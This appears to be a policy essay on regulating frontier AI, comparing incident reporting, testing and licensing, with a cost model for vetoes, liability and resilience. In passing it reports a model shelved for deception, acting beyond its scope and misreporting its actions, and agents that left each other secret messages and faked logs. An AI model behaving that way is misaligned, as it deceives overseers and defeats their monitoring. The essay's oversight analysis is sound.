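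Computing may cost an institute more than salaries. At the prices in AISI's Zero Energy test, 300 attempts at one difficult task cost about $50,000. Running 20 such tests on each of 30 models would cost $30 million a year, but IFP's larger budget allows only about $6 million for computing. An institute that saves money by running shorter tests may miss what a model can do. AISI raised this risk in July, warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (quoted in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A law could require developers to provide free use of their models during official tests, leaving the institute to pay mainly for staff.

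### Accepting another country's results

If Britain, the United States and the EU each tested all 30 models, they would need about 93 testers between them, and Larkfield would have to arrange secure access three times. Cooperation could reduce both numbers. The British and American institutes published their first joint test of a new model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, and tested OpenAI's o1 together the next month.

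In November 2024, the European Commission and nine countries, including Canada, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Shared software helps reduce these differences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes, and evaluators in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing tool. But an error in a shared tool would affect the results of all the institutes that use it.

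Governments already accept one another's test data in other fields. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept chemical safety data from laboratories in other member countries if the tests followed agreed methods and quality rules. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical.

The same approach would suit AI. If the American institute found that L4 answers 35% of the toxin questions correctly, a regulator with a limit of 40% could approve the model and one with a limit of 30% could refuse it, without either repeating the test. Both regulators would need the transcripts, the prompts and the exact version of the model, because Larkfield might sell L4 with a different filter in Europe.

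Accepting another country's decision requires much more trust. Other aviation regulators had long relied heavily on the FAA's approval of American aircraft, but after the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, European regulators grounded the plane a day before the FAA did. They did their own review and let it fly again about two months after the FAA had.

American institutes may find it hard to win that trust in AI. According to NIST's page, the US center has the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the AI Office could reasonably hesitate to rely on a favorable report from it about L4. The June draft in Congress would have provided for coalitions with like-minded governments, but mainly to promote technical standards, including American ones. Classified tests are another obstacle, because an ally can't check a result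 if it isn't allowed to see the questions.

Institutes can start most easily with open-weight models, because they don't need the developer's permission to test them. CAISI has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Testers in London or Tokyo can download the same weights, repeat CAISI's tests and compare results.

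## How the instruments compare and combine

The law determines what happens after a model does badly in an institute's tests, however good those tests are. The table compares the three kinds of law on five questions.

| | Incident reporting | Testing without a veto | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After something has gone wrong | Before release, if the developer responds to the result | Before release, or earlier if the law covers training or internal use |
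| What officials must know | Which events matter | How to measure dangerous abilities | How much danger is too much |
| Main cost to developers | Staff time and bad publicity | Staff time, deep access and perhaps weeks of waiting | The same, plus lost sales if officials refuse |
| What a mistake by officials costs | They miss a warning among trivial reports | False reassurance, or a scare over a safe model | The public loses a safe model, or gets a dangerous one with official approval |
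| How easily they can undo it | Easily, by changing the reporting rules | Fairly easily, by publishing a correction | They can reverse a refusal, but not the delay or the release of weights |

Licensing takes effect earliest, but officials need to know the most to use it well. They can run a good reporting system without knowing how much danger is too much, which is the best argument for starting with reporting. But reporting suits harms that people can repair. If a model hijacks a website, people can still fix the site after the hijacking is reported, whereas a report that someone has used a model's published weights to make a weapon comes too late.

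Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, ask whether companies can comply with a proposed rule and whether compliance would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. They doubt that licensing language models would do much against biological weapons. Many people were alarmed in 2023 when students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia.

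That was a fair objection to the fears of 2023, but it is much weaker for hacking in 2026, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network itself, whereas Wikipedia only provides information.

Guha and colleagues don't argue for the alternatives to licensing either. They warn that disclosure rules may require information nobody can collect, that registration criteria may not track risk, and that auditing is "effective but expensive". Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a short version of the same analysis, adds that a licensing agency would need months, if not years, to set its criteria and testing standards.

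### When a veto is worth its cost

Suppose officials review 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous. Their test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If they block every model the test flags, they hold back

(1 × 0.8) + (19 × 0.1) = 0.8 + 1.9 = 2.7 models a year

on average. Only 0.8 of those 2.7 are dangerous, or about 30%. The test also misses 0.2 dangerous models a year, or one every five years.

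Let H be the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model, and D the cost of holding one model back, including the cost to customers who have to wait for it. The veto is worth having if

0.8 × H > 2.7 × D, which means H > 3.4 × D

If a hold lasts 90 days and costs $3 million a day, D is $270 million and the veto breaks even when H is about $910 million. H is an average, so it depends on how likely a disaster is as well as how bad. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, H is $10 billion, and the veto prevents $8 billion of expected harm a year at a cost of about $730 million. If the worst case is a $10 billion hack with the same 1% chance, H is $100 million and the veto costs about nine times as much as the harm it prevents.

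The break-even point also moves with the length of the hold and the quality of the test.

| What changes | Models held back per year | Dangerous ones among them | Break-even harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 0.8 | $0.91 billion |
| A hold lasts 30 days | 2.7 | 0.8 | $0.30 billion |
| The test wrongly flags 2% of safe models | 1.18 | 0.8 | $0.40 billion |
| The test wrongly flags 30% of safe models | 6.5 | 0.8 | $2.2 billion |
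| The test catches 40% of dangerous models | 2.3 | 0.4 | $1.6 billion |
| One model in 100 is dangerous | 2.14 | 0.16 | $3.6 billion |

False alarms matter so much because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. The last row is a reason to keep a licensing law narrow, because a lower compute threshold would cover many ordinary models, and more of the models officials held back would then be harmless.

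Licensing also stops being the best policy if H is too high. Of the 17.3 models that pass each year, 0.2 are dangerous, or about 1.2%. If H is above roughly $23 billion, releasing even a model that passed does more expected harm than holding it back, so officials should block every model, which amounts to a general pause. With this test and these costs, licensing is therefore the best policy only if H is between about $0.9 billion and $23 billion. For a trillion-dollar disaster, that range corresponds to a probability between 0.09% and 2.3%. Tests can't measure a probability that precisely, so people can agree on every other number here and still disagree about whether to license models or stop releasing them.

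The calculation so far leaves out the wait for test results. If all 20 models wait 30 days, at $3 million a day, the wait costs $1.8 billion a year, about two and a half times as much as the holds. Including it raises the break-even harm for the whole system to about $3.2 billion. But if developers have to wait for the results of a compulsory test, the wait costs the same with or without a veto, so it is a reason to test earlier rather than an argument against the veto. Larkfield, for example, had four and a half months to fit in a 30-day test of L4.

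All this assumes that Larkfield can fix a dangerous model during the hold. If it can't, the hold becomes a ban and costs much more.

### What companies do without a law

Companies sometimes hold back a model voluntarily. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

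This is good evidence that a developer will act on a bad test result even when nobody can force it to. The decision was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for most developers, though. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. If it had decided that the model was good enough, no American statute on frontier models would have let officials overrule it.

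A veto is less valuable if developers already hold back risky models voluntarily. Suppose that, without any law, they hold back 70% of the dangerous models that the test flags and 30% of the safe models it flags. A veto would then hold back only 0.24 more dangerous models and 1.33 more safe ones a year, and its break-even harm would double to about $1.8 billion. The veto would still matter for a developer that ignored its test results, and lawmakers can't know in advance which developer that will be.

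Competition makes restraint hard to keep up. In September, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. If one laboratory waits two months and a rival doesn't, the rival gets the customers. A law that made both wait would remove much of that disadvantage, at least between companies it covers.

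OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, and OpenAI describes this as a goal rather than a standard it already meets.

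OpenAI has also let in outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's pilot assessors. These are substantial steps, but OpenAI can end them at any time.

### What compliance costs

There are few reliable public figures on what frontier rules cost developers. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. But high-risk systems are products such as hiring software, so the estimate is of little use for predicting the cost for a model like L4.

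Financial auditing may be a better guide to the cost of an annual audit. After Enron, Congress required public companies to have their internal controls audited. A 2005 survey by Financial Executives International found that companies with average revenue of about $5 billion spent $4.4 million each on this in the first year, or just under 0.1% of revenue. For Larkfield, that would equal the cost of a day and a half's delay. Writing frameworks should cost even less, since CSIS found that the state laws mostly mirror what leading developers already do.

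Waiting is therefore likely to be the main burden, though newcomers will also notice the fixed costs. In her critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan compares audits and tests to a tollbooth that startups reach just as they enter the frontier tier. She points out that the blueprint doesn't say where the threshold lies or who pays.

### Why the instruments depend on one another

If Larkfield's license requires L4 to score below 40% on toxin questions, somebody has to choose the 40%. Officials can't choose it sensibly unless the test's scores track real danger, and they can't find out whether the scores do that without knowing what happens when people use the models.

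Testing has failed this way in medicine. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate when Epic tested it. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, problems that nobody could have learned about from the original test.

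Incident reports can improve AI tests in the same way. METR's discovery that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked their logs gives testers two behaviors to look for in the next model. Without a duty to report, testers would learn of such behavior only when a company chose to disclose it or a victim noticed.

Rost takes a broader view of accountability, in which officials must be able to see what a company does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. He rates the FDA's regulation of medical devices that contain AI as strong because it meets all three requirements. Reporting mainly lets officials see what a company does. A test without a veto can also make the company justify itself if it has to answer the findings, and a license adds the power to impose consequences. But the FDA's success may not carry over to frontier models. By early 2025 the agency had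 authorized more than 1,250 AI devices, but most were narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI.

Khan similarly thinks that building up tests and assessors would take several years, though OpenAI's blueprint covers this work in single sentences. Even agreeing on definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and she notes that four years later officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

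### Which to introduce first

California began with transparency and reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended collecting reports of harm partly to show where existing regulators needed new powers. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment defend starting with a law that produces evidence, because governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait.

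SB 53 has produced little evidence so far, and the state's first annual summary isn't due until 15 months after Newsom signed the law. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest runs will grow more than fivefold over those 15 months.

Dario Amodei once favored this order too, writing that transparency legislation was "the right place to start". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replied that this looked dangerously naive if powerful AI was only a year or two away, as he believed. By June 2026 he wanted compulsory tests and a government veto. Transformer's argument about speed is convincing even if one doubts his forecast. Models advanced from the British institute's weakly defended practice network to its hardened one in about seven months. A legislature that spends a year on each step would be regulating models from two or three generations ago.

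Another possible order is to start with voluntary testing and make it compulsory later, which lets a testing office learn its job before companies depend on it. In OpenAI's version, testing would become compulsory only once CAISI is ready, so it would never become compulsory if Congress never funded the staff. A fixed start date would put pressure on Congress to provide the money, but the office might not be ready by then.

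Emergency powers are the quickest to use, since a Secretary needs only a legal basis and a reason. But without tests and reports, officials may have to act on secondhand accounts of a jailbreak, as they apparently did in June. Emergency powers make more sense as protection while the rest of the system is being built than as a substitute for it.

Congress can start one step before finishing another. A single law could give officials an emergency power immediately, subject to quick review by a judge, and require incident reporting to start within a month and access for testers within three. Before getting any power to block releases, the testers could spend a year recording which models they would have blocked, then check what those models did after release.

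Such a trial would show fairly quickly if the test had a high rate of false alarms. With the numbers above, the testers would wrongly flag about two safe models in the first year, compared with about six if the false-alarm rate were 30%. The trial would provide much less evidence about how many dangerous models the test catches, because only one appears each year and it might do no visible harm. Legislators who want good evidence of the test's ability to catch dangerous models before they grant a veto might have to wait a decade.

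### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say the debate puts too much weight on controlling models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defenses that doesn't depend on making every model safe or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, the most neglected of these defenses and think it should become central.

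Resilience also protects against models that licensing cannot control. A hospital that repairs a flaw in its network is protected whether an attacker tries to exploit that flaw with L4, a stolen copy of L4 or a foreign model with published weights. A licensing authority could have stopped only L4. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, treats resilience as part of national competitiveness as well.

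In the error model, resilience lowers H. If better defenses cut the expected harm from a dangerous model from $10 billion to $5 billion, the veto prevents $4 billion a year instead of $8 billion and is still worth having. If they cut it to $500 million, the veto costs more than it saves. So resilience could eventually replace a licensing law, but only for dangers that defenders can reduce that far, which may include software flaws. It is harder to say what resilience would mean against a model that has escaped its developer's control.

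Kapoor and Narayanan also argued in their earlier essay that drastic measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology. But the two camps agree on a good deal. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and co-authors who expect much faster change support transparency from developers, independent audits and government capacity to track AI. All three would be useful whether H is large or small.

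### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so officials don't have to decide in advance how safe a model must be. Larkfield knows more about L4 than any regulator, and if it expects to pay for the damage, it has a reason to use that knowledge to prevent it. This works well when Larkfield can afford to pay for the harm. If L4 breaks into a hospital's network and causes $50 million in losses, a court can make Larkfield pay all of it.

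It works badly for the disasters that frontier laws mainly address. Suppose Larkfield is worth $50 billion, and a $200 million safety measure would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The measure is worth 0.0005 × $1 trillion, or $500 million, to society. But Larkfield can't lose more than it has, so the measure is worth only 0.0005 × $50 billion, or $25 million, to the company, and Larkfield won't buy it.

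Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer charges for the risk every year and can demand better security before it offers cover. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site and share larger losses through a common pool, which brings total cover to about $16 billion. But the limit on cover creates the same problem. If Larkfield had to carry $10 billion of insurance, halving the risk would reduce the fair premium by only $5 million a year, so the $200 million measure would still not pay for itself unless it lasted 40 years.

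Insurers also need data on past losses to set a price, and incident reports could supply it. Companies would report more freely if Congress kept the official report out of court, as it does in aviation, while leaving victims free to prove their case from other evidence. Khan finds that OpenAI's blueprint offers only a single principle on liability for severe harm, so Congress still has to settle questions such as whether incident reports can be used in court.
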